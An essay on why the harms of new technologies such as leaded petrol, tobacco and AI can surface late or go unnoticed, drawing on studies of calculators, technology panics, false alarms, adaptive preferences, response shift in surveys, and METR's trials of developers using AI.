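At the 1925 conference, Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that 27 months of public use without poisonings was enough to call leaded petrol safe. That would have been reasonable for a poison that acts within weeks, but lead can do harm slowly at low doses. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

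Tobacco shows how badly a short study can miss harm. Americans smoked the most cigarettes per adult in the early 1960s, but the death rate from lung cancer among American men did not peak until about 1990. A researcher who checked on new smokers after 27 months would have found almost no cancer. For more than twenty years, Americans smoked less while more men died of lung cancer because of earlier smoking, so anyone who compared the two trends year by year might have thought that giving up cigarettes was dangerous.

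Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill avoided the wait by studying people who had already smoked for decades. They asked about 40,000 British doctors how much they smoked and then recorded who died. Within four and a half years, 84 men aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer. The yearly lung cancer death rate per 100,000 was 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

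Hill's earlier work had already linked smoking with lung cancer, but the statistician Ronald Fisher was not convinced. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he suggested that some people might inherit both a taste for tobacco and a tendency to develop cancer. The steady rise in deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked does not entirely rule this out, because the people most prone to cancer might also smoke the most. But his theory does not explain why lung cancer became common within a couple of generations, which is too fast for a population's genes to change.

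Social harms may have long delays too. ChatGPT became available to the public in November 2022. A child who started using it for schoolwork at eleven will not start a full-time job for several more years, and if she failed to learn some skill, her employer may be the first to notice. Nobody yet knows whether AI has such delayed effects, or how long the delays are, but a few years without visible harm are weak evidence of safety for any effect that works through education or careers.

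### Who paid for the research, and other causes of delay

Latency explains only part of the forty years. Needleman and Gee's chapter on lead appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of histories of hazards that governments were slow to control. Several causes of delay recur in it. Companies and officials treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, for asbestos, the gases that damaged the ozone layer and mad cow disease as well as for lead. They relied on statistics collected for other purposes. They weighed immediate, visible benefits against distant, uncertain harms, and they expected critics to prove harm.

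The way research was funded made that last demand almost impossible to meet. For decades Kehoe held nearly all the data on lead, and people who disagreed with him could lose their income. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. When the National Academy of Sciences assembled a panel on airborne lead in the early 1970s, it appointed Kehoe and employees of Ethyl and DuPont as consultants and left Patterson out. The panel's 1972 report found no evidence of toxicity at low levels.

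Some industry-funded results were true, including the finding that the Mexican villagers had lead in their bodies. The damage came from letting one laboratory with one funder decide what that finding meant. After 1970 the US government put significant money into studying lead in children for the first time since 1925, and strong evidence of harm followed within nine years.

Governments can also base a standard on the exposure that is already common. In 1982 the United Kingdom set the blood lead level that called for action at 25 micrograms per decilitre. In a panel within the chapter on lead, Erik Millstone writes that officials took the figure from a survey that found the vast majority of people already below it, so meeting it required no further action. If the average had been higher, the same reasoning would have produced a laxer limit.

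These histories call for some caution because the agency chose authors who had been closely involved in their subjects, and Needleman was a leading opponent of the lead industry, which attacked him personally. The agency's collection of late lessons also consists mostly of warnings that proved right, though it reviewed false alarms separately. The cases therefore show how people can fail to recognize harm, but not how often warnings prove right.

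### How the argument over lead ended

Patterson's work had established the natural level of lead. To find out whether typical levels did harm, researchers had to compare children who carried more lead with children who carried less. Herbert Needleman did this with milk teeth, because lead builds up in teeth over years, while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. He collected shed teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the teeth's lead content with the children's intelligence and behaviour.

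None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning. Those with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower, and their teachers rated them as more distractible and less organised. Ten years later, they were 7.4 times as likely to have dropped out of school. A five-point drop across a whole population, which industry called small, would raise the share of people with IQs below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cut the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%, on the usual scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

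Differences between groups of children could have had other causes, such as poverty, and in 1988 a British advisory group still would not say that urban lead levels at the time were definitely harmful. The case grew stronger as study after study found effects that increased with exposure. Lanphear and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of seven groups of children followed over time. A rise in blood lead from 1 to 30 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of nine IQ points, six of them in roughly the first ten micrograms. The steepest loss was in the range that officials had considered safe. The US government's threshold for elevated blood lead in children fell from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 25 in the 1980s and 10 in the early 1990s.

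The remaining dispute was over the source, since people also took in lead from paint, food cans and water pipes. Two events in the 1970s helped to settle it. General Motors decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and so needed lead-free petrol to protect them. The government also ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol and won in court when the manufacturers sued. Meanwhile, a national health survey had begun to measure lead in the blood of a sample of Americans. Exposure was widespread. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) reported that only 22% of people had less than 10 micrograms per decilitre.

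Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, describes the two declines as closely correlated. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint in the same era, so petrol may not account for the entire long-term fall. But air measurements also fit the link to petrol, since airborne lead fell by 71% between 1975 and 1984 while the lead used in petrol fell by 73%. The blood survey could detect the change because it was running while lead was being removed from petrol. Had it begun in 1985, researchers would have had one low reading and no way to tell what had lowered it.

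Researchers estimated the full harm only later. Lanphear and colleagues attribute 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes worldwide in 2019 to lead, along with 765 million lost IQ points among children. These estimates apply risks found in cohort studies to whole populations, so they have large uncertainties, and they cover lead from every source, not just petrol. Even so, heart disease hardly came up in the decades of argument about leaded petrol. Henderson had warned of hardening arteries in 1925, but doctors looking for colic and convulsions would not have blamed lead for a heart attack at sixty.

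### No blood test for social effects

Lead was unusually easy to study. A single blood sample reflects the lead a person has absorbed from exhaust, paint and food combined, and a given result means much the same in Ohio as in Mexico. There is no comparable measure for AI. Hours of use are a crude measure, since one pupil may spend an hour asking a chatbot to explain fractions while another spends it copying out answers. People who never use AI still receive AI-written scams and compete with AI-written job applications, so, like Kehoe's factory workers, they are not an unexposed comparison group.

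Lead also does nothing useful in the body, so any reduction is an improvement. AI use can bring benefits as well as harms, so a change from earlier conditions isn't necessarily damage. There is also no natural level to return to. By 2021 people already relied on search engines, spellcheckers and satellite navigation, so the years just before ChatGPT are a typical baseline in Patterson's sense. They may still be the right baseline for judging what AI has changed, but using them means deciding not to count any earlier losses.

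The greatest difference between lead and AI may be that lead exposure left physical evidence. In the 1960s, Patterson could measure lead pollution from the 1750s in snow buried in Greenland, and Needleman could measure a child's early exposure from a tooth. We can know how well an average office worker could write a report or check a contract in 2021 only if someone tested a group of them at the time and kept the questions.

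## When is change not damage?

Even a good test from 2021 would settle only part of the question. Suppose researchers repeated it today with AI switched off, and office workers wrote worse reports than before. Their unaided performance, meaning how well they do a task without AI, would have fallen. Whether that counts as damage depends on what the workers gained in exchange and whether anyone still needs the old skill. People have feared such losses many times, and some of the losses never happened or were clearly outweighed by the gains.

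### Calculators in the classroom

Pocket calculators are the most thoroughly studied case. When they became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers worried that children would stop being able to do arithmetic. Researchers compared pupils who used calculators with those who didn't. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports of these comparisons, containing 529 measurements of achievement and attitude. He and Donald Dessart published the results in 1986.

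Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. They also liked mathematics more and felt more confident about it. The pencil-and-paper result works as a withdrawal test, which measures what happens when people lose access to a tool, and here the pupils kept their skill without calculators.

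The exception was Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use at that age seemed to damage basic skills. Perhaps it replaced practice that children needed while learning long multiplication and division, though one bad result among a dozen grades could also be chance.

Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, applied Hembree's method to 53 studies. In the version she published in 2003, which added one study, pupils' skills improved when calculators were used in both teaching and testing. When pupils were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not held them back. These findings are less positive than Hembree's, but still far from what parents had feared.

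Later advice to English schools kept the distinction by age. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, recommend that primary pupils not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils have freer access. They rate the evidence as strong. They also found that calculators can build arithmetic skill when teachers combine them with mental methods, and that pupils taught this way tend to use calculators less often and more effectively.

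Nearly all of the evidence on calculators comes from schools that kept teaching arithmetic. Most of the experiments lasted weeks or months, so they can't show what would happen if a country stopped teaching it for twenty years. The closest AI equivalent is a pupil who writes her own essay and then asks a chatbot to criticise it. The calculator studies didn't measure anything like a pupil handing in an essay the chatbot wrote, and only trials of AI use itself can show whether she loses skills.

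### Plato's complaint about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about a god who offers writing to an Egyptian king. The king objects that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on written marks instead. He adds that pupils who read a great deal without being taught will seem wise when they are not.

Plato was probably right that writing weakens memory. Albert Lord, who recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia in the 1930s, met men who could perform songs thousands of lines long with no text. He concluded that singers lost the art once they began to think of a song as fixed words on a page. The singers recomposed each song as they performed it, which is not quite the memorising Plato had in mind, but it is an ability that literate societies mostly lack.

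Hardly anyone would give up writing to regain the memory skills it replaced. Writing lets a person consult a law or a medical text without finding somebody who remembers it, and compare two accounts made a century apart. It is also dependable enough that a reader rarely needs her memory as a backup, because the words on a page stay the same.

The king's other warning, that pupils can seem wise without being so, has held up better. This can happen whenever showing the signs of understanding takes less effort than understanding. Books made it somewhat easier, but a reader still had to put the argument into her own words, and chatbots will do that for her.

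### Worries that faded without an answer

Anyone looking for reassurance can find many more examples of past alarm about new technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Similar alarms followed about comic books, television, video games and social media.

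Orben, a psychologist, argues that these episodes follow a cycle. People grow anxious about a new technology, usually because they fear for children, and blame it for a problem they already worry about, such as juvenile crime. Politicians gain by taking up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory from studying the previous technology, so they start again with the same crude questions about whether the new one causes addiction or aggression. Before they can answer, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

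On her account, the public calmed down in each of these cases because people moved on, not because of evidence. If parents stop complaining about chatbots in 2030 because they have started complaining about household robots, nobody will have learned anything about chatbots.

Orben's cases are mostly worries that people now find funny, so they can't show that early concerns about a technology generally turn out to be wrong. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on fear of technology within psychology, claims that such concerns prove exaggerated and then wrong as the technology spreads. In one of Orben's own sources, from 1935, Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, listed the inventions that had frightened parents before radio did. They included the telephone, the cinema, the cheap paperback and the car. Cars went on to kill a great many children and, in Britain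 at least, to keep many others indoors.

Orben expects that seriously harmful new technologies will appear sooner or later and fears that researchers will be too slow to catch them. She borrows a point from David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, society has usually built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague have since argued in the journal *Science* that research on digital harms, including those from AI, moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

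### A count of false alarms

Environmental health has a systematic study of false alarms. The European Environment Agency's histories of ignored warnings did not show how often warnings are wrong, so Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had described as needless regulation. They found 88 and counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

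| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| No government ever regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against the risk would create or did create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, extra maize planted in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force, which it did not, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976. The vaccination did the most harm. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The disease was at least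 five times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner's count is not strong enough to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They drew the 88 cases from critics of regulation, so the result mainly shows that the critics chose poor examples. We can't tell from it what share of all warnings prove right. Among only the cases they classed as real or false, one in eight was false, which is still a minority but no longer negligible.

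The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies then found no link, but in the meantime many British parents had refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner class this as an alarm that led to no government regulation, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But an account of the harm done by unfounded fear should surely include it.

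The verdicts are open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected to the criteria in the original journal article, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. He argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. The list includes monosodium glutamate, for example, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration still classes the flavouring as generally safe.

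A sceptic would naturally object that the result doesn't carry over to social effects, and that seems mostly right. For chemicals, Hansen and Tickner could consult expert panels at the World Health Organization and similar bodies, but no such panel has ruled on whether television made children passive. Governments also seldom regulate social technologies in time, so under these rules most of the panics in Orben's history would count as undecided or unregulated, and almost none as false alarms, however mistaken the worriers were. People also disagree about which social changes are harmful, while they rarely disagree about whether bladder cancer is.

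### Why 2021 is not automatically the right comparison

A fixed baseline keeps measurements from drifting, but it doesn't make the earlier state a good one. In 2021, for example, a tenant with poor English who wanted to challenge her landlord over a deposit had to pay someone to write the letter or give up. Now a chatbot drafts it for her in a minute. She depends more on software than she did in 2021, but she also gets her deposit back.

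A researcher could compare the tenant's situation with her own in 2021, with where she would be today if nobody had built chatbots, or with some idea of what every citizen ought to be able to do unaided. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, and choosing between them is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. Asking the tenant helps but isn't decisive, because people can come to want less when less is available to them, a pattern philosophers call adaptive preferences.

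Status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for things as they are, can make a harmless change look like damage. *The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to check for it. If someone thinks that reducing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask her whether increasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence, which many people oppose raising by medical means but would be horrified to see lowered.

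Suppose a school plans to let pupils draft their essays with AI. It expects their unaided writing to get a tenth worse and will use the time saved for two more hours of science a week. A parent objects. Would she want pupils to have two hours less science a week than they had in 2021 to make their unaided writing a tenth better? If she rejects that too, she believes the 2021 timetable had the balance almost exactly right.

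She may have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs or unknown risks can justify keeping things as they are. She might also argue that the timetable was probably near the best one because schools had spent decades adjusting it. That argument is weaker than it seems, because schools made those adjustments before AI changed the value of an hour of writing practice.

Her best answer is that for some abilities, a certain level is enough. A town needs a certain number of fire engines; one fewer is dangerous and one more wastes money. If pupils in 2021 wrote just well enough to work out an argument on paper, then a drop is serious and a rise is merely pleasant. This passes the test. But she is then defending the level pupils need, which somebody can investigate, and her argument no longer depends on the level they had in 2021.

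Later, the same bias will instead make losses seem normal. By 2035 the status quo will include whatever people have lost, and managers may find it absurd to ask their staff to practise without AI for even a day a month.

### Obsolete skills and capacities that someone still needs

Calculators give a fairly clear example of the difference between change and damage. Ralston, in *Let's Abolish Pencil-and-Paper Arithmetic*, argued that schools should drop written methods and teach mental arithmetic alongside the calculator. Suppose a clerk wants 8% of 1,250 and types 0.8 instead of 0.08. The screen shows 1,000. She doesn't need long multiplication to see that something is wrong, but she does need to know that the answer should be about 100. The written method may be obsolete, but she still needs a sense of size to check the calculator's answers. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence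 of what works in maths teaching* similarly suggests that teachers show pupils how to estimate an answer before working it out on a calculator.

A skill can also matter only when the machine that replaced it fails. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officers to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Sailors had not needed the skill in the meantime, but the Navy had come to think a satellite failure was more likely.

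In public life, jurors have to weigh testimony, and voters have to judge whether a minister's excuse makes sense. An AI system might do both better than most people. But a jury exists partly so that citizens, and not only experts, decide who goes to prison. A jury that can only repeat an AI system's opinion no longer does that, even if the opinion is more accurate than the jurors' own would have been.

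As AI systems become more capable and reliable, human checking helps less and can start to do harm. Suppose a checker catches half of an assistant's errors but also wrongly changes one in every 200 correct answers. If the assistant gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong, she removes 50 errors and adds about 4 or 5. If it gets only one wrong, she removes half an error on average and still adds about 5. With these invented figures, her checking adds more errors than it removes once the assistant gets fewer than about 1 in 100 answers wrong. Firms that keep paying for it after that make their work less accurate.

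People who want to preserve human judgement can reasonably reply that an error rate of one in 1,000 is only as trustworthy as the people or systems that marked the answers. A low average is also weak evidence against two risks, because the calculation treats errors as unrelated and equally harmful. If thousands of firms use the same assistant, one flaw can produce the same wrong answer in all of them at once, and an attacker who has hidden instructions in a document will aim for the most harmful errors.

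Other AI systems can do some of this checking, probably better than most people. They are weakest as a safeguard where they share the first system's flaws, which can happen when developers train both on much the same data. Finding out whether they share those flaws takes independent judgement.

Neither reply requires everyone to keep every skill. A bank needs enough people who can audit its systems and run it by hand for a week, and it can let the rest of the staff forget how. The number has to allow for retirements and bad luck, and the people have to practise. But a small group of experts can't stand in for everyone else in the capacities that citizens use in public life.

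Estimates of who still needs which skills will often be wrong, so it matters how hard a lost skill is to recover. Collingridge advised choosing technological options that are easy to correct, and the same advice applies to skills. If office workers could relearn report writing in a few months, a mistake about its value would be easy to fix. A firm that has let its last experienced auditors retire can't recover as quickly, because nobody is left to teach their replacements.

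## Can people's own reports show whether they have adapted?

Interviewing that firm's remaining staff might not reveal the loss. They could sincerely say the work is going well, and it might be, until they need an experienced auditor. Surveys are still the cheapest way to find out how people are coping with AI, and only the people themselves can answer some questions, such as whether they feel lonely. But rising satisfaction and fading worry are as ambiguous as fading complaints, because people may have lowered their standards or grown tired of worrying.

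### Good health reported by people in poor health

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey held near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective word. Yet Indian widows tended to have especially poor health and nutrition. Sen concluded that the women had quietly accepted their condition.

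Nussbaum relies on the general deprivation of widows, not on medical examinations of the women surveyed, so the survey doesn't prove that these women were ill. But if their answers were accurate, they were far healthier than the widowers, which is hard to believe.

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) explains why such acceptance can make sense. People who see no prospect of change can spare themselves disappointment by wanting less and taking pleasure in "small mercies". Sen warns against treating a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. He prefers to ask what people are able to do or be, such as whether they can read or avoid preventable illness.

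In 2002 Sen made a similar argument about whole populations, which *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes at length. Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives of any Indian state, but its people reported by far the most illness. People in states such as Bihar, who died younger and had poor schools and clinics, reported the least. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Sen thought that people with more education and better medical care were more likely to recognise an illness as treatable.

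Srinivasan and colleagues tested Sen's idea on individuals, using a 2014 national survey, and found the opposite pattern, with people of lower social and economic status reporting more illness. An earlier analysis by other researchers found that people without schooling had about two and a half times the odds of reporting a recent sickness as people educated beyond secondary school. But a study within Kerala fit Sen's idea, with the highest-spending group 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest.

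These results may conflict less than they seem to. Neighbours often share the same clinics and similar ideas of what counts as illness, so differences between their answers can reflect real differences in health. People in distant states may also differ in what they count as illness. Part of Kerala's excess in reported illness could also be real, because its people live long enough to develop the diseases of old age. Similarly, a survey might correctly identify which employees of one firm have the most trouble with AI. But a firm that trains its staff to spot AI errors could easily report more errors than a firm that doesn't, even if it has fewer.

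Asking about concrete effects reduces the problem. In the 1950s, India's national surveys mostly counted people as ill if they had to stay in bed or couldn't do their normal activities. Later surveys counted anyone who felt unwell. Srinivasan and colleagues criticise this change for adding a second layer of subjectivity. Similarly, a survey about AI fraud can ask whether people lost money to it in the past year instead of how safe they feel.

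Complaints can even rise because conditions are improving. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and pressed local officials for clean water and electricity. A survey that measured only discontent would have made the programme look like a failure.

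### Learning to want less

The political theorist Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On his account, a preference is adaptive if circumstances produce it without the person's control or awareness. Elster distrusts such preferences as a guide to social decisions, and contrasts them with wants that people have reflected on and endorsed. He thinks adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, whereas people rarely unlearn what experience has taught them.

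Nussbaum replies that Elster's view condemns a lot of healthy adjustment. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who give up such ambitions are better off for it. She thinks feudal peasants' resignation to inequality was different because they had stopped wanting things that everyone has a right to. She argues that Elster needs an account of which goods matter most to draw that distinction, and he doesn't supply one.

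Suppose an illustrator loses her commissions to image generators and retrains as a teacher. Two years later she says she never much liked drawing for clients. Elster would ask how she came to think so. Nussbaum would also ask whether she had lost something everyone should have, such as a secure living. If the new job is secure and she enjoys it, her change of mind may be no worse than the opera singer's.

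Disabled people have good reason to object when outsiders discount their contentment. Many say they have good lives, and many deny that disability is a disadvantage. Jessica Begon's *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues that habitually mistrusting people whom others already ignore is itself unjust, but that accepting every report of satisfaction could hide mistreatment.

Someone who became disabled as an adult has lived both ways, so she knows more about the difference than someone who has only imagined it. When she says her life is good, there's usually no better evidence. But her contentment doesn't show that she can get into a town hall that has no ramp, and anyone can check whether she can. In the same way, an office worker who no longer writes her own reports can tell a researcher whether she enjoys the job more, but she may not know whether she could still catch a serious error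 in a report.

### When the inner scale moves

Health researchers have long worried that patients' answers change meaning between one questionnaire and the next. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a definition of response shift that includes three kinds of change. In recalibration, a person's standard changes. A patient who rated her back pain at 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the more severe pain of a kidney stone. In reprioritisation, a person's values change, so that she gives more weight to family and less to career when she rates her life as a whole. In reconceptualisation, a person's understanding of what she is rating changes, so that "health" might come to mean living independently instead of having no disease.

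Readers could answer a survey about online information differently if they come to expect fewer accurate pages, care less about accuracy, or start calling a page trustworthy because it is well written.

The best-known method for detecting recalibration is the then-test. Suppose a researcher asks Ana in 2024 how far she can trust what she reads online, on a scale from 0 to 10, and she answers 6. In 2028 she answers 6 again, so nothing seems to have changed. The researcher then asks her to re-rate what she read in 2024 by her current standard, and she says 8. Subtracting her original 2024 rating from the revised one (8 − 6) suggests that her standard has become 2 points more lenient. Subtracting the revised rating from her 2028 rating (6 − 8) suggests that what she reads has become 2 points less trustworthy, a decline that her more lenient standard had hidden.

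*Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* studied patients six months after brain tumour surgery. A nurse told them to judge their earlier state afresh instead of copying their old answers, but this method still depends on their remembering that state. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the problem with an imaginary patient called Bill, who rates his health at 5 out of 10 six months after a prostate operation. He now rates his health before the operation at 9, because he has since learned how bad the symptoms can get. His file shows that he rated it at 3 at the time, when he was very anxious, but he has forgotten that anxiety. His health has improved by 2 points if measured against the file and declined by 4 if measured against his retrospective rating (the then-test), and neither figure is clearly the right one.

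*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee ligament surgery, reports that nobody has found a valid way to separate recalibration from faulty memory. To reduce the effect of poor recall, the study ignored shifts smaller than a tenth of the scale. Results can also depend on when patients are asked. In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, breast cancer patients looked back at their starting condition on two different dates. On the first date they seemed to have recalibrated their ratings of fatigue but not of overall health, and on the second date it was the opposite.

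Ana has to remember back four years, not six months. If she believes the past was like the present, she will rate her 2024 reading at 6 and the then-test will show no change. If she tends to see decline everywhere, as in the illusion of moral decline, she will rate it too high.

Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described in 2004, don't rely on memory. A researcher asks people to rate their own situation and then, on the same scale, the situations of invented characters. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two people rate a character differently, the researcher attributes the gap to their different standards. In King's study, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the characters.

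The researcher could describe two characters to Ana. Maria finds serious errors on one in ten pages she reads, and Tom finds them on four in ten. Ana would rate both characters in both years.

| | 2024 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating of her own reading | 6 | 6 |
| Her rating of Maria's reading | 7 | 9 |
| Her rating of Tom's reading | 3 | 7 |
| Position of Ana's own rating | between Tom's and Maria's | below both |

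In 2024, Ana thought her reading was more reliable than Tom's. By 2028, she thought it was less reliable, although she gave it the same rating as before.

The method assumes that Ana judges herself by the same standard as the characters, and that the descriptions mean the same to her in both years. The first survey also has to include the characters, and few surveys do. A more basic weakness is that vignettes correct for how people use the scale, but not for what they fail to notice. If false pages become more convincing, Ana will notice fewer errors, and she may honestly place herself above Maria even though more of what she reads is wrong. She would then be like a villager in Bihar who is ill and doesn't know it.

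### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

To find out whether people notice changes in their own work, researchers need to measure that work independently. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this by timing experienced software developers (16, according to Fortune) between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks on open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

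Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. When measured, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The margin of error on the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the speedup they reported is well outside that range.

Instructing an AI tool and waiting for it may feel like less effort than writing code. If so, the developers did benefit from easier work, but they mistook the ease for speed.

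The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR worried that people would take it as proof that AI was not useful, although its own research had shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one or two hours. The finding about self-assessment is more likely to last, because the professionals were judging familiar work they had just done and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

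METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster. In both groups, the margin of error ran from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

The true speedup was probably larger, because the people who expected most from AI were the hardest to study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for this reluctance, though it had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also ran several AI agents at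 once, which made their time hard to record.

METR's repeat trial went ahead, although some developers refused to take part. METR believes the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstated it by reporting that the refusals had prevented METR from repeating its study.

People may be reluctant to work without AI because it helps them a great deal, or because working without it has become harder than it used to be. A trial that compares work with and without AI at a single time can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a developer once needed 100 minutes for a task, and now needs 110 without AI and 90 with it. The trial would measure an 18% time saving from AI, but she takes only 10% less time than she did before she used it. METR's results don't show that its developers had lost any skill. To find out, researchers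 would have to compare the developers' unaided work with the same kind of work from before they used AI.

### Products that people use and wish did not exist

People may also refuse to give something up because everyone else still has it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Real payments gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

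According to an earlier summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users would have wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram if others in their network stayed on. Economists usually treat such sums as a measure of how much a product benefits its users. But users would also have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The first amounts therefore partly measured what users would lose by being left out. Counting that loss, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off than if the platform had not existed. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that students without accounts would have paid $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

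The participants were American college students, who are unusually connected, and they were guessing what life without the platforms would be like. Still, the experiment shows that most users can wish a product had never existed even when its use is widespread and they are strongly reluctant to stop.

Researchers could give students the same choices about chatbots. A student might pay for a subscription because her classmates hand in polished essays, even though she would prefer that nobody in the class had one. They would need to ask how much money she would accept to give it up alone, and then how much she would pay or accept for the whole class to give it up. METR's developers revealed something about only the first amount. AI may prove less of a trap than TikTok, because many of its uses don't depend on what other people do. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain her blood test results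 benefits whether or not her neighbours use chatbots.

### Surveys of worry about AI

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50% in 2025. A steady level of worry, like a steady number of complaints, doesn't show whether the harm is growing or shrinking.

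Pew kept its wording the same, but what people understood by "artificial intelligence" had changed. In 2021 many respondents would have thought of voice assistants or face recognition, and by 2025 many would have thought of chatbots. Part of the rise may therefore come from people answering about a different thing, which is close to what Sprangers and Schwartz call reconceptualisation.

In 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 386 experts for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI*, and 45% predicted that people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, once AI plays a much larger part in life. A single round of predictions can't show whether people are adapting, though the Center could later compare the predictions with what happened.

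Unprompted complaints offer more detail. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million posts on the discussion site Reddit from January 2025 to June 2026. They found about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. Some topics surged after particular events on AI platforms, while others grew steadily, including worries about AI agents leaking private data and about employers adopting AI too early. Of 50 flagged posts that were checked, about 30% were not about AI harm, although a later step removed some of these errors. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as noisy traces of harm and note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated.

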